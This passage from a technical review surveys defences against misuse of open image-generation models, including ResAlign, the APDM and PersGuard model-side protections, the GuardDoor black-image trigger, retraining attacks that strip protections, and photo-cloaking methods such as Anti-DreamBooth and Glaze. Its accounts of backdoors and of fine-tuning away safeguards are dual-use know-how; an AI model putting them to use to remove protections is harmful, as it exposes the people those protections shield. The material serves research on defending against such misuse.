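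The condition-number method described earlier seems to require the opposite, since it makes the harmful loss far steeper in some directions than in others. Whether the two aims conflict depends on how the developer raises the condition number. Suppose a loss has two directions, each with a curvature of 1, ignoring the sign. The sum is 2 and the condition number is 1. Lowering one curvature to 0.01 raises the condition number to 100 and cuts the sum to 1.01, which serves both aims. Raising one curvature to 100 and leaving the other at 1 gives the same condition number but a sum of 101, and an innocent step in the steep direction could then change the harmful loss a great deal.

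So a developer can pursue both aims by flattening some directions further, and the aims conflict only if the developer creates steep ones. Flatness alone does little to stop a determined attacker. If both curvatures fall to 0.01, training is slow at the usual step size, but the condition number, which determines how slow training is at the best step size, is still 1. An attacker can therefore train quickly by choosing a larger step size. The plateau that Nguyen and colleagues recommend, with small gradients around the released weights, is consistent with what ResAlign aims for. This two-direction example cannot show whether a real U-Net can have both properties without losing quality, so it would be worth training an image model for both.

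### Damage that the usual scores miss

The evidence that ResAlign preserves image quality comes partly from FID and from the CLIP score between prompt and picture, which fell only from 31.17 to 31.03. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that such scores can miss damage that leaves pictures attractive and roughly on subject but makes details wrong, such as the number of vases or the colour of a bird's beak.

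They used TIFA, a benchmark that turns about 4,000 prompts into more than 25,000 questions, such as how many dogs a picture shows. A model that can read images answers them, and the score is the percentage of correct answers. All the models below are versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. DES is a safety method that retrains the text encoder to move unsafe prompts towards a safe target.

| Model | TIFA | Counting questions only | CLIP score | FID |
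|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 76.3 | 63.6 | 26.5 | 17.2 |
| RECE | 74.8 | 61.1 | 26.0 | 17.5 |
| DES | 71.6 | 59.3 | 25.5 | 16.2 |
| STEREO | 69.9 | 61.9 | 24.6 | 21.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 63.1 | 44.5 | 23.9 | 20.7 |
| MACE | 62.6 | 55.5 | 23.8 | 24.9 |

DES is the clearest example of damage that the usual scores can miss. Its FID is better than the original model's, yet it lost almost five points on TIFA and 13 on questions about food. The paper's title is slightly too strong for the other methods. MACE, AdvUnlearn and STEREO also did visibly worse on FID and CLIP, so the usual scores understate their damage but still show it. On a second benchmark, MACE drew two requested objects together in 8.8% of cases, down from 34.9%.

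For methods that retrain the text encoder, Yousaf and colleagues trace the loss to the vectors that represent prompts. Safety training moves these vectors closer together and changes which prompts are neighbours. If "three dogs" and "two dogs" get nearly the same vector, the image network has little information to distinguish them. Methods that shrank the spread of the vectors more tended to have lower TIFA scores. Within DES, scores fell most in the question categories whose vectors had contracted most.

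Adding two terms to DES, one to preserve the spread and one to preserve the neighbours, raised its TIFA score to 75.4. The average success rate of prompt-based attacks rose only from 1.0% to 1.2%, so much of the damage was avoidable.

Their main comparison does not include Meta-Unlearning, ResAlign or PGU. ResAlign may avoid this problem if it leaves the text encoder unchanged, but MACE and STEREO lost accuracy through changes to the U-Net. ResAlign's FID in Li and colleagues' tests was 18.2, almost the same as AdvUnlearn's 18.3, and AdvUnlearn lost 13 points on TIFA. ResAlign's CLIP score was two points higher, which is encouraging, but a company choosing a base model for product pictures should check whether a ResAlign model still generates the right number of objects.

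## Released models that protect particular people and marked images

A developer can predict that some users will try to train nudity into an open model, but not whose photographs they will use. Three defences from 2025 therefore involve the person who wants protection. With APDM and PersGuard, that person gives the developer a few photographs, and the developer trains the model so that personalization on pictures of that person fails. With GuardDoor, the person sends in a picture and gets back a marked copy. If someone tries to edit that copy with the model, the model produces a black image.

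The protection is part of the released weights, so anyone who downloads the model can try to remove the protection with further training. A study from October 2026 measured how quickly such training removes it.

### APDM: a model that fails to learn one face

*Perturb a Model, Not an Image* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) presents APDM, short for Anti-Personalized Diffusion Model. The protected person supplies a few ordinary photographs (four in the tests on faces) and does not have to alter any pictures. The protection does not rely on a trigger in the photographs, so it should take effect whenever someone fine-tunes the model on that person.

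The simplest way to build such a model would be to reverse the training loss on the person's photographs and add DreamBooth's prior-preservation term to keep the rest intact. This fails because, as discussed for IMMA, training can keep lowering the combined loss without limit by wrecking the model. Lee and colleagues instead argue that it cannot work because no small step improves both terms at a minimum of the combined loss. That is a weaker reason, since it is true of any sum of two losses, including APDM's own.

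APDM's loss does level off. It compares each photograph of the person, $x^-$, with a generic portrait, $x^+$, that the original model generated. Let $e_\theta(x)$ be the squared error of the model's noise prediction on an image, and $e_\phi(x)$ the same error for a frozen copy of the original. The loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[(e_\theta(x^-)-e_\phi(x^-))-(e_\theta(x^+)-e_\phi(x^+))\big]\Big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}} .$$

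The term in square brackets measures how much worse the model has become at the person's photographs than at generic portraits. With $\beta=1$, widening this gap from 0 to 2 lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.13, but widening it from 5 to 7 lowers the loss by less than 0.01, so further damage gains little. A larger $\beta$ makes the loss level off at a smaller gap, which may be why protection was much weaker at $\beta=10$.

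APDM also simulates the attack before each change to the model. It runs 20 steps of personalization on the person's photographs, calculates the protective gradient after each step, and applies the sum of the 20 gradients to the weights the simulation started from. It repeats this procedure 800 times.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DreamBooth normally reached a DINO similarity of 0.70 to the person's photographs, but only 0.14 with APDM. Similarity was 0.45 when APDM omitted the simulated attack and 0.34 when it simulated only five steps. A measure of visible distortion also rose sharply, so the attacker probably got broken pictures rather than clean portraits of somebody else.

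The protection also worked on photographs the developer had never seen. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 4, 8 or 12 new pictures of the person, similarity stayed between 0.16 and 0.20. This matters because an attacker will use whatever photographs they can find.

The protected model was slightly worse at generating other images. Its FID rose from 26.0 to 28.9, and it lost almost three points on the TIFA benchmark. It could still learn a cat, a sneaker and a pair of glasses about as well as the original could. But none of these is a face, and a model that could no longer learn any face would pass both this test and the protection test. The results therefore don't show whether someone could still personalize the model with their own portrait.

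### PersGuard: a protective backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden response, trained into a model, that a particular input triggers. Attackers normally use backdoors to cause harm, but *PersGuard* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) uses one to protect people. The protected person again supplies photographs. The developer then trains the model to produce a harmless image when a prompt contains a phrase such as "a [V] person", the kind that DreamBooth users attach to a new subject. In the tests on faces, the harmless image showed Superman. Other versions add a warning sign to the picture or leave the subject out.

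Fine-tuning would normally overwrite such a link. PersGuard's answer is to train the model on the protected photographs before release, with the same loss that an attacker would later use. The full objective is

$$L=L_{\text{backdoor}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{prior}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{retention}} ,$$

where $L_{\text{prior}}$ preserves the response to ordinary prompts and $L_{\text{retention}}$ is the attacker's loss on the protected photographs. An attacker who fine-tunes on those photographs starts with a low loss, so the gradients are small and the weights hardly move, which leaves the backdoor in place. Fine-tuning on somebody else's pictures starts with a higher loss, moves the weights further and removes the backdoor. IMMA does the reverse and tries to keep the attacker's loss high.

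The retention term was essential. Pictures generated after personalization had a DINO similarity to the protected object of 0.94 without the term and 0.77 with it. In a separate test, one model protected five celebrity faces at once. Similarity to the real faces fell from 0.75–0.91 to 0.51–0.55, and all five came out looking like Superman.

These results are for an attacker who uses the captions and photographs the developer expected. Liu and colleagues also tested other captions and photographs, and built a second version that trains on varied captions and rare words. The table gives DINO similarity to the protected subject, which was about 0.83 on unprotected models in comparable tests.

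| The attacker uses | Basic PersGuard | Version with varied wording |
|---|---|---|
| Expected captions and photographs | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Unexpected captions | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Photographs the developer has not seen | 0.88 | 0.56 |

The basic version offered almost no protection in the last two cases, the second of which is the usual one for a real person. Varied wording helped considerably, but PersGuard was still well behind APDM's result on unseen photographs, though the two papers used different subjects and base models.

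The attacks also lasted only 50 training steps. PersGuard relies on the weights hardly changing, and they could change more over 500 steps. Textual Inversion, which doesn't change the weights, largely got around the backdoor. Similarity fell only from 0.79 to 0.66, probably because the method searches for a new word vector that doesn't set off the trigger.

PersGuard has shown encouraging results on a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3.5, which is a diffusion transformer rather than a U-Net. It cut similarity from 0.74 to 0.29. However, the choice of harmless response affects honest users. The model also became much worse at learning other subjects of the same class, such as a different dog, when the response was the warning sign, but not when it was a substitute object.

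### GuardDoor: marked pictures that turn black

Someone can misuse a photograph by asking an image generator to edit it, without any fine-tuning. *GuardDoor* (Zeng, Cao and Lin, 2025) blocks such edits in the autoencoder, before the model applies the prompt.

The owner sends a picture to the developer, who passes it through an ordinary autoencoder and returns the result. This leaves a faint pattern that differs from picture to picture, and the pattern serves as the mark. The developer also retrains the encoder $f$ of the model to be released, leaving its decoder $g$ unchanged:

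$$\min_f\;\lVert g(f(x))-x\rVert_2+\alpha\,\lVert f(h(x))-f(x_{\text{black}})\rVert_2 .$$

$h(x)$ is the marked copy of $x$. The left-hand term keeps unmarked pictures intact, and the right-hand term gives marked pictures nearly the same latent as a plain black image.

For GuardDoor, Zeng and colleagues trained the encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 3,600 celebrity portraits and paintings. They asked GPT-4o, a model that can read images, to rate from 0 to 10 how well 400 other images were protected. GuardDoor scored almost 10. After five kinds of image processing that people use to weaken protections, it scored between 7.2 and 9.6. Two methods that only perturb the picture scored between 4.1 and 6.1, with or without processing. On portraits from a collection not used in training, GuardDoor's lowest score was 6.3.

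Marking a picture takes 0.03 seconds, so the method could handle millions of pictures. The retrained autoencoder left unmarked photographs and paintings almost unchanged.

The choice of mark may cause a problem that this check would not detect. The mark used in the tests came from Stable Diffusion's own autoencoder, which also decodes every picture that Stable Diffusion generates. An honest user who generates a landscape and then tries to change the sky might therefore get a black rectangle.

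### Four requirements, and an attempt to remove the protection

GuardDoor's tests processed the pictures but left the model alone. Liu and colleagues likewise leave attempts to detect and remove PersGuard's backdoor to future work. With open weights, an attacker can retrain the model itself, and Kang, Park and Ahn (2026), in *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, make resistance to this one of four requirements for protection built into a released model:

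- Protection effectiveness: the model should prevent the actual misuse of protected pictures, meaning the edit or the personalization. A change in its internal values is not enough.
- Clean fidelity: it should treat unprotected pictures as it did before.
- Compatibility: it should respond to protection tools that people already use, so that they need not process their published pictures again for each developer.
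- Tamper resistance: the protection should survive attempts to train it out of the weights, within a stated scope and computing budget.

GuardDoor is not compatible with other marks because it responds only to its own. It should be, since photographers can hardly be expected to mark every picture separately for each company that releases a model.

Kang and colleagues then tested tamper resistance on Stable Diffusion 2.1. They marked images with perturbations from Mist, an existing tool for protecting artworks. They trained the autoencoder on 3,602 paintings to turn marked images into a high-contrast pattern, a step they call alignment. To attack this protection, they retrained the encoder to treat marked images like ordinary ones.

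To resist it, they continued training the aligned model against simulated attacks. Simulations of three to five steps were far too short, moving the encoder's weights only 2% to 4% as far as ten epochs of the real attack did. One full simulated epoch moved them 59% as far. In both cases, the direction of movement only loosely matched that of the real attack.

Training through a whole epoch of attack at every step would be very expensive. Kang and colleagues instead run one such attack per training epoch and record the resulting change in the weights, $\Delta$. Each short simulation then starts from $\theta+\Delta$ instead of the current weights $\theta$. The objective is

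$$L=L_{\text{pres}}(\theta)+\lambda L_{\text{meta}}(\psi),$$

where $\psi$ stands for the weights at the end of the simulation. $L_{\text{pres}}$ maintains the protection and the clean fidelity of the model as released, and $L_{\text{meta}}$ asks for both after the attack. Because the method treats $\Delta$ as a fixed number, it never has to calculate gradients through the long attack.

Kang and colleagues measured protection by making the same edit to a marked picture and its unmarked original, then calculating the LPIPS distance between the two results. A large distance means the mark spoiled the edit. The original model, without any alignment, scored 0.225, so they count the protection as removed at or below that level. The right-hand column shows how closely the new autoencoder's output matches the original autoencoder's on unmarked pictures. Higher values mean a closer match.

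| Training | Protection before the attack | After 20 epochs of attack | Clean reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment only | 0.751 | 0.118 | 30.9 dB |
| With short simulated attacks | 0.764 | 0.107 | 29.8 dB |
| With long simulated attacks | 0.743 | 0.622 | 25.7 dB |

Alignment alone failed within one epoch, and short simulations didn't help. Both models ended well below 0.225, which suggests that the attack also cancelled the effect Mist's perturbation has on its own. Only the long simulations preserved most of the protection.

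In doing so, they made the model's output considerably worse for everyone else who uses it. A drop from 30.9 to 25.7 decibels means that the squared error more than triples, because the scale is logarithmic. The result also varies between runs. A second run with identical settings kept a score of only 0.495 after 20 epochs and 0.424 after 50.

Each of the attack's 20 epochs was one pass through 73 paintings by Monet. The original alignment processed a little over two pictures per second on a single gaming graphics card. If the attack ran at the same speed, it would take about 11 minutes. Kang and colleagues call their result "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security" and advise people not to rely on it for any work that must not be edited.

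The attack was also mild in some respects. It changed only the encoder, although the defence had modified part of the decoder too, and nobody tuned it against the defence. The experiments cover only one protection tool at one strength and one base model, and they use paintings rather than faces. One of the 100 test pictures was never protected.

The score cannot distinguish a working protection from a ruined model. When Kang and colleagues removed the loss that preserves the released model's behaviour, the autoencoder could no longer reproduce ordinary pictures at all, but it still scored 0.291 after the attack, above the removal threshold.

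Finally, the test assumes that the attacker cannot get the original autoencoder, since restoring it would undo the protection without any training. Stable Diffusion 2.1's original autoencoder is public, so the experiment simulates a future model that a company releases only in protected form. Even then, older unprotected models would remain available, as they do with immunization.

### Who would enrol

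Lee and colleagues argue that privacy rules such as the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, require service providers to prevent personalization once a person requests that protection. This argument suits a company that runs personalization on its own servers, because it can update the model after each request. It is a poor fit for open weights because many people will probably think of enrolling only after someone has made a deepfake of them, when the model is already on thousands of computers.

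Early enrolment is more realistic for celebrities and politicians, who know that they are targets and have staff to file requests. Even for them, the methods may not scale. APDM takes about nine hours per subject on one workstation graphics card, so protecting 1,000 people in sequence would take more than a year. A large company could afford the computing, but a harder problem is that each new round of training may weaken the protection of people who enrolled earlier, much as repeated deletions can bring back pictures that seemed to have been removed from a model. Lee and colleagues' conference slides list protecting several subjects, and continuing to add protection over time, as future work.

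PersGuard's protection weakened only slightly as Liu and colleagues added more subjects of the same class, though faces that all share one class are the hardest case.

Someone also has to decide which requests to accept. Liu and colleagues expect requests from individuals and government agencies, and they call for verified requests and open disclosure. Verification is necessary because a government could make its leaders' faces unlearnable to block satire, and users of the model would not be able to tell why personalization had failed. But confirming that a request comes from the person in the photographs probably requires an identity document as well.

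The developer would then hold the names and faces of people who have particular reason to fear misuse of their pictures. This risk is smaller with APDM because its protection carried over to unseen photographs, so a person could submit a few that are already public and keep the rest private.

Another risk of PersGuard is that the released weights may have partly learned the face they are supposed to hide, because its retention loss trains the model on the protected photographs. Before any company offers PersGuard to the public, it should test whether removing the backdoor makes that face easier to generate than it was in the original model.

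GuardDoor has people send the developer only pictures they plan to publish anyway, but these are the unmarked originals, and a leak would give attackers clean copies. This risk seems avoidable. The mark comes from an ordinary autoencoder, so owners could apply it at home, as Kang and colleagues assume for Mist, without showing the developer their pictures. But photographs that are already online, or that other people took, have no mark, so people would still have to enrol their faces to protect those.

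## Perturbing personal photographs so that fine-tuning fails

People who don't want to depend on a model's developer can add a protective perturbation to their photographs before posting them, so that a model fine-tuned on the photographs learns a poor likeness. PhotoGuard and DiffVax also alter photographs, but they protect against editing, which doesn't change the model's weights.

### How Anti-DreamBooth chooses the changes

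Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, describe the defender's problem at two levels, as IMMA does for weights:

$$\max_{\delta^{(i)}}\;L(\theta^{*},x^{(i)})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i L_{\text{DB}}(\theta,x^{(i)}+\delta^{(i)}),\qquad\lVert\delta^{(i)}\rVert_\infty\le\eta .$$

The $x^{(i)}$ are the person's original photographs, and the $\delta^{(i)}$ are the changes to them. The attacker minimizes the DreamBooth loss $L_{\text{DB}}$ on the altered photographs. The defender wants the attacker's finished model to have a high $L$, the ordinary noise-prediction loss, on the originals.

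An exact solution would require a new DreamBooth run, about 15 minutes on a data-centre processor, after every small change to the pixels. Le and colleagues instead alternate between training a surrogate model and changing the pixels. Each round of their main method, ASPL, has three steps:

1. Copy the surrogate and briefly fine-tune the copy on a few unaltered photographs of the same person.
2. Change the pixels of the photographs that the person wants to publish, so that the copy's training loss on them rises.
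3. Fine-tune the surrogate itself on the altered photographs, as the attacker would, and start the next round from there.

The pixel changes use projected gradient ascent:

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi_{\eta}\big(x_k+\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta',x_k))\big),$$

where $\theta'$ stands for the weights of the copy. Every colour value in the picture moves by the same small amount $\alpha$, in whichever direction raises the loss. If a value leaves the perturbation budget, the projection $\Pi_\eta$ moves it back to the limit.

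This is a shortcut, because raising the surrogate's loss on the altered picture does not necessarily achieve the objective, which is a high loss on the original picture after the attacker's training.

A digital photograph stores a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255 for each pixel. A budget of 8/255 allows each value to move by at most 8 steps, or about 3% of the range. A pixel with the values 200, 150 and 120 could therefore become anything between 192, 142, 112 and 208, 158, 128. Such a change is hard to see, but a picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values. If $g_j$ is the slope of the loss for value $j$, the best perturbation raises the loss by roughly

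$$\eta\sum_j|g_j| .$$

With $\eta=8/255$ and an average slope of only 0.00001, the total is about 0.25, which is as large as many ordinary training losses.

Budgets are hard to compare between papers because they depend on the range of pixel values. The default budget in *Anti-DreamBooth*, 0.05, is almost 13 steps on the 0–255 scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but about 6 if they run from −1 to 1. The measured distortion is a better guide. Le and colleagues report 34.6 decibels at this budget, which corresponds to a typical change of $255\times10^{-34.6/20}$, or just under 5 steps.

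The method was tested on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 50 people from each of two face collections, VGGFace2 and CelebA-HQ. On VGGFace2, ASPL raised the share of generated images without a detectable face from 7% to 63%, and the average face-match score in the remaining images fell from 0.63 to 0.33. Protection was weaker on CelebA-HQ, where the share without a face rose from 10% to 31% and the score fell from 0.68 to 0.50. A simpler version with a surrogate trained once on clean photographs did slightly better on CelebA-HQ, so ASPL's alternation seems to matter less than the paper suggests.

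In a study with 40 viewers, the number of images that showed the right person fell from 3.7 to 1.2 out of six, so an attacker could often still pick out a usable one.

### Noise levels, transformations and sets of photographs

ASPL picks the noise level for each step at random. Some levels are of little use because when the latent is almost pure noise, it retains little of the photograph, so changing the pixels hardly affects the model's prediction. SimAC, published in 2024, searches for the levels at which a perturbation does the most damage and also disturbs the values inside the network.

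MetaCloak, from the same year, addresses two other uncertainties. The defender doesn't know how far the attacker's training has progressed, so MetaCloak uses a pool of surrogates from different stages of fine-tuning. The attacker may also receive a cropped or blurred copy, so MetaCloak applies a random transformation $g$ before calculating the loss and maximizes the average, $\mathbb{E}_{g}[L(\theta,g(x+\delta))]$. This favours perturbations that still work after such transformations.

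JPEG compression is harder to include. It splits the picture into small blocks, converts each block into frequencies, divides every frequency value by a fixed number and rounds the result. If the divisor is 10, values of 7.3 and 7.4 both round to 1 after division, and decompression returns 10 for both. The slope is therefore zero, and the optimizer gets no information about how to make the perturbation survive compression. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (Fardin, Alam and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rounding when computing the picture but treats its slope as 1 when computing the gradient.

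The evidence for Fardin and colleagues' version is very thin. They perturbed four portraits, compressed them at nine quality levels and measured the surrogate's loss, but didn't fine-tune a model on the images. The loss was higher than with PhotoGuard at all nine levels, by 0.125 on average, but PhotoGuard disturbs the autoencoder and doesn't try to raise this loss. They write that the largest gains came with heavy compression, but their table shows the largest gain with no compression. A drafting note to fill in the exact numbers remains under the table.

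The methods above perturb each photograph without trying to make the perturbations resemble one another, but DreamBooth learns what a set of pictures has in common. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Protection Against Personalized Text-to-Image Synthesis via Cross-image Consistency Constraints*, demonstrate this by putting marks on training photographs. A mark shared by all the photographs appeared in the generated images, but no marks appeared when each photograph had a different one.

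Their method, CAP, therefore gives a person's protected photographs a slightly similar style. A standard image network turns each photograph into a feature matrix $f$, with one row per feature and one column per position. The product $G=ff^{T}$ records which features occur together, such as redness and vertical stripes, regardless of where they are in the picture. CAP then maximizes

$$L-\lambda\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert G_i-\bar G\rVert_2^2 ,$$

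where $\bar G$ is the average over the person's $N$ photographs. At each step it tries several values of $\lambda$ and keeps the one that leaves the training loss highest.

The table shows the share of generated images with no detectable face, and the face-match score, which counts those images as zero. The PAP method optimizes the perturbation for many possible prompts.

| Method | CelebA-HQ, no face | CelebA-HQ, match | VGGFace2, no face | VGGFace2, match |
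|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPL | 11% | 0.425 | 44% | 0.178 |
| PAP | 10% | 0.380 | 74% | 0.082 |
| SimAC | 72% | 0.108 | 62% | 0.145 |
| CAP | 89% | 0.043 | 77% | 0.081 |

CAP improved clearly on SimAC, but on VGGFace2 it hardly beat PAP, which had given little protection on CelebA-HQ.

### Hierarchical Anti-Aesthetics

Hierarchical Anti-Aesthetics (HAA), by Songping Wang and colleagues, also uses human preferences to guide the perturbation. The team trained one model to predict which pictures people like and another to do the same for faces. The surrogate reconstructs a picture from the altered photograph, and both preference models score it. The optimizer then changes the photograph's pixels to lower those scores and raise the usual training loss.

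HAA's published formula standardizes the scores within each batch by subtracting their average and dividing by their spread. Two pictures with scores of 1 and 3 become −1 and 1, and so do two pictures with scores of 11 and 13. This is puzzling because making every picture uglier by the same amount would leave the objective unchanged, unless the software treats the average and the spread as constants when it calculates the gradient.

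The software probably does something like this, because the scores clearly affect the results. On CelebA-HQ, 28% of the generated images contained a detectable face with HAA, compared with 72% without the aesthetic terms and 84% when random numbers replaced the scores. With GoodAC, the best competing method, 38% did. HAA reduced the face-match score from 0.498 without protection to 0.117, though the test covered only ten people from that collection. HAA takes about eight minutes and needs 30 gigabytes of graphics memory, more than most home computers have.

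### A model that generates the perturbation

Park, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, train a small diffusion model once to avoid running a new optimization for each photograph. The model, which they call the protective diffusion model (PDM), generates a suitable perturbation for any photograph in about a second.

Its training objective starts from the residual $r=\hat\epsilon-\epsilon$, the difference between the noise that the surrogate predicts and the noise actually added. The attacker's loss is $\lVert r\rVert^2$, and its gradient is

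$$\nabla_\theta\lVert r\rVert_2^2=2J^{T}r ,$$

where $J$ describes how the prediction changes with the weights. Changing $r$ therefore changes what the attacker's model learns. The PDM pushes the residual $r_p$ of every protected photograph in the same direction, that of the average residual $r_t$ of one chosen target image:

$$L_{\text{TRP}}=-\frac{\langle r_p,r_t\rangle}{\lVert r_t\rVert_2} .$$

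Minimizing the distance between $r_p$ and $r_t$ is not equivalent to using $L_{\text{TRP}}$, and it can help the attacker. For example, if the residuals are single numbers, with a target of 1 and a current value of 2, the distance shrinks when the current residual falls to 1, which also lowers the attacker's loss. $L_{\text{TRP}}$ instead rewards an increase to 3.

Park and colleagues compared the possibilities using the same optimizer and budget for each. The combined score is the share of images with a detectable face multiplied by their face-match score, so a lower score is better for the person in the photographs.

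| Objective | Size of the residual | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 40.5 | 0.406 |
| Raise the loss in any direction | 57.4 | 0.346 |
| Minimize the distance to the target | 33.2 | 0.360 |
| Push along the target direction | 52.1 | 0.069 |

Simply raising the loss produced the largest residual but little protection, so the shortcut behind Anti-DreamBooth is much weaker than it looks. The result also undermines the case for MetaCloak-JPEG, which is based only on the surrogate's loss. It may also explain why an early attempt by Le and colleagues failed. They pulled all of a person's photographs towards one target, and the face-match score on VGGFace2 fell only from 0.63 to 0.57. A different measure of closeness might have worked better.

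To train the PDM, Park and colleagues first computed 10,000 perturbations in the usual way and trained the model to reproduce them. They then trained it directly on $L_{\text{TRP}}$, often after compressing, resizing or adding noise to the protected picture. The whole process took about 34 GPU hours. The main comparison used four protected photographs for each of 20 people, and the attack was a short LoRA training run on Stable Diffusion 1.5. RID is an earlier method that also trains a network once.

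| Method | Time for one photograph | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | 0.443 |
| RID | 0.26 s | 0.362 |
| MetaCloak | 1,667 s | 0.331 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 92 s | 0.311 |
| PhotoGuard | 4.3 s | 0.151 |
| PDM | 1.04 s | 0.061 |

The PDM's perturbation was slightly more visible than the others, but a weaker version that was less visible than most of them still scored 0.084. A shortened version that took 0.16 seconds also outperformed every competitor. About 61% of the images generated after PDM protection still contained a face, so much of the protection comes from the face no longer resembling the person.

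Speed matters most for whole albums. Perturbing 1,000 photographs of one person would take about 17 minutes with the PDM, nine hours with Anti-DreamBooth and almost seven days with MetaCloak, excluding software loading time. A social network could plausibly use the PDM on every upload.

### No method leads on every measure

PhotoGuard did better in this test than Anti-DreamBooth and MetaCloak, although its purpose is to prevent editing. But in the HAA tests, a closely related method, Mist, gave the weakest protection on CelebA-HQ, well behind ASPL. Those tests used full DreamBooth training on Stable Diffusion 2.1 instead of LoRA on version 1.5, so the ranking may depend on the attack.

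Which method does best also depends on the measure. In *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization*, Ye, Chen and Wang (2025) compared eight methods on faces and artworks. The table gives the face results for the four methods that each came first on one measure. LIQE and CLIP-IQA are learned scores of picture quality, so low values suggest protection. High values suggest protection on FID and on BRISQUE, which estimates visible distortion.

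| Method | LIQE | BRISQUE | FID | CLIP-IQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 2.92 | 9.8 | 200 | 0.860 |
| ASPL | **1.02** | 6.2 | 356 | 0.562 |
| PhotoGuard | 1.99 | **19.9** | 363 | 0.767 |
| MetaCloak | 1.19 | 10.5 | **381** | 0.597 |
| SimAC | 1.05 | 12.8 | 363 | **0.526** |

PhotoGuard came first on BRISQUE and last of the eight on LIQE. ASPL even reduced distortion in the generated images, as measured by BRISQUE, whereas Le and colleagues had found a large increase. None of these scores measures whether the person is recognizable.

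Ye and colleagues also found that protection varied considerably from person to person, mainly because DreamBooth is sensitive to its training photographs. Good average protection therefore does not guarantee that a particular person's photographs are protected.

### When the attacker's model is different

In 2023, a mismatch between the surrogate and the attacker's model seemed a minor problem because Stable Diffusion was the only large open model series. Le and colleagues found that perturbations made on version 1.4 protected about as well against version 2.1 as those made on 2.1. CAP's protection also weakened only slightly with this switch.

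Most methods failed against the larger changes in SDXL, which has a different autoencoder, text encoders and U-Net. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL on faces they had protected using Stable Diffusion 1.5, the combined score was 0.662 without protection and 0.461 with the PDM. Five other methods, including PhotoGuard and Anti-DreamBooth, scored between 0.685 and 0.701, no better than without protection.

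HAA's results on FLUX are also weak. Its face-match score was 0.375, three times its score on Stable Diffusion 2.1, and competing methods scored about 0.40. Songping Wang and colleagues say that HAA remains effective on FLUX, but that is hard to judge without a score for unprotected photographs on the same model.

Using several surrogates helps within one family of models. Le and colleagues combined three versions of Stable Diffusion, which raised the share of images without a face on version 2.1 from 62% to 70%. Park and colleagues suggest training the PDM on several different architectures, since the extra training would be needed only once, but they have not tried it. Attackers can also weaken the perturbation by processing the photographs, or avoid fine-tuning by using an identity encoder, as later sections describe.

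### Mixing protected and unprotected photographs

Two studies tested what happens when an attacker also has unprotected photographs. Both used four training photographs throughout and replaced some of the protected ones with unprotected ones. The scores come from images generated with the prompt "a photo of sks person", where "sks" is the rare word that stands for the subject.

| Protected / clean | Anti-DreamBooth, face found | Anti-DreamBooth, match | HAA, face found | HAA, match |
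|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / 0 | 37% | 0.33 | 28% | 0.12 |
| 3 / 1 | 50% | 0.43 | 63% | 0.29 |
| 2 / 2 | 71% | 0.53 | 69% | 0.39 |
| 1 / 3 | 92% | 0.61 | 72% | 0.43 |
| 0 / 4 | 93% | 0.63 | 100% | 0.50 |

The two methods' match scores are not comparable, because Le and colleagues averaged only over images with a face, while images without one counted as zero, according to the HAA study. That rule doesn't quite fit the HAA figures, because with one protected photograph, the average score for images with a face would be 0.43/0.72, or about 0.59, which is higher than with no protection.

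Even so, clean photographs clearly weakened the protection. With HAA, a single clean photograph more than doubled both the share of generated images with a face and the match score. When half the photographs were clean, 71% of the images generated under Le and colleagues' protection contained a face, and the match score was not far below the unprotected level, though they describe the protection as still effective at that point. The HAA paper's claim that even one protected photograph helps is true only in that the scores fell a little.

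Because CAP treats photographs as a set, it could be particularly vulnerable when some of the training photographs lack its shared style, which should then have less influence. Guanyu Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested such mixtures.

Le and colleagues hope that social networks will one day protect every upload, with support from lawmakers. This could help a teenager opening a first account, if friends' pictures are protected too. It would do little for a politician with thousands of press photographs already online.

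## Cloaking artworks against style imitation

An illustrator's style is less definite than a face, but its brushwork, colour and line are present in nearly every picture the illustrator posts. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) write in *Glaze* that an imitator needs as few as 20 artworks and about 18 minutes of fine-tuning on an old gaming graphics card. They cite the case of the American illustrator Hollie Mengert, whose style a Reddit user copied and released as a model that anyone could download.

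Glaze, a free program from the University of Chicago, adds a protective perturbation called a cloak to an artwork before the artist posts it. A model fine-tuned on cloaked works should still learn to draw the artist's subjects, but in somebody else's style.

### How Glaze shifts a style

Shan and colleagues first tried two older cloaks designed to defeat face recognition. Both did poorly on art, even at strengths that left obvious marks. A face-recognition network keeps mostly the features that identify a person, while the encoder of an image generator must keep enough to rebuild the whole picture, including its objects, layout and colours. A cloak that shifts all these features therefore wastes most of its allowed distortion on ones the artist doesn't mind a model learning.

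Glaze concentrates on style. Nobody has a formula for style, so the program uses a restyled copy of each artwork as a guide:

1. Choose a target style. Glaze averages the encoder's features over a few works in each candidate style, and over the artist's own works. It then picks at random among the styles whose distance from the artist's lies between the 50th and 75th percentiles. The tests used 1,119 candidates.
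2. Make the copy. Stable Diffusion repaints the artwork in the target style and keeps the subject and composition roughly the same.
3. Compute the cloak. Glaze changes the original's pixels slightly, so that the encoder gives it features closer to those of the copy.

For an artwork $x$, target style $T$, restyled copy $\Omega(x,T)$ and encoder $\Phi$, the last step minimizes

$$\lVert\Phi(\Omega(x,T))-\Phi(x+\delta)\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,\max\big(\text{LPIPS}(x,x+\delta)-p,\;0\big)$$

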